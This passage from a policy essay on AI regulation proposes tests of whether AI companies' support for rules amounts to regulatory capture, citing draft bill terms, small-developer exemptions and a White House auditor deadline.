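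The agency should also be able to update its standards without waiting for Congress. Lobbyists could exploit that power, so the agency would have to publish its evidence and reasons, as the court required of the Department of Agriculture in 2024. If states can set stricter rules, a company that captures the federal agency would still face regulation by states such as California. And if legislators published the draft bills that companies give them, the public could compare a company's lobbying with its essays without relying on leaks.

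The next text Anthropic gives to Congress will be the best evidence of whether its support for regulation is capture. If the text includes licensed evaluators, a power to block training even when no catastrophe is imminent, and no broad preemption, the October draft will look like a mistake that Anthropic corrected in response to criticism. If Anthropic drops those terms again, the November essay should count for little. OpenAI and Google could show that they are serious about regulation by supporting a specific bill with penalties.

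One test of Sacks's charge is whether a company that supports regulation would accept an exemption for small developers' low-risk models, as it should if its concern is catastrophe, or resist it to keep a barrier to entry. Small developers' compliance costs, and the number that stop training large models after a law takes effect, would show whether the law had created such a barrier.

The White House accord provides an earlier test. Hashim and colleagues report that the president's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If companies miss the deadline without consequences, or cite the auditors as a reason to oppose the bills in January, the accord will have helped them delay binding rules.
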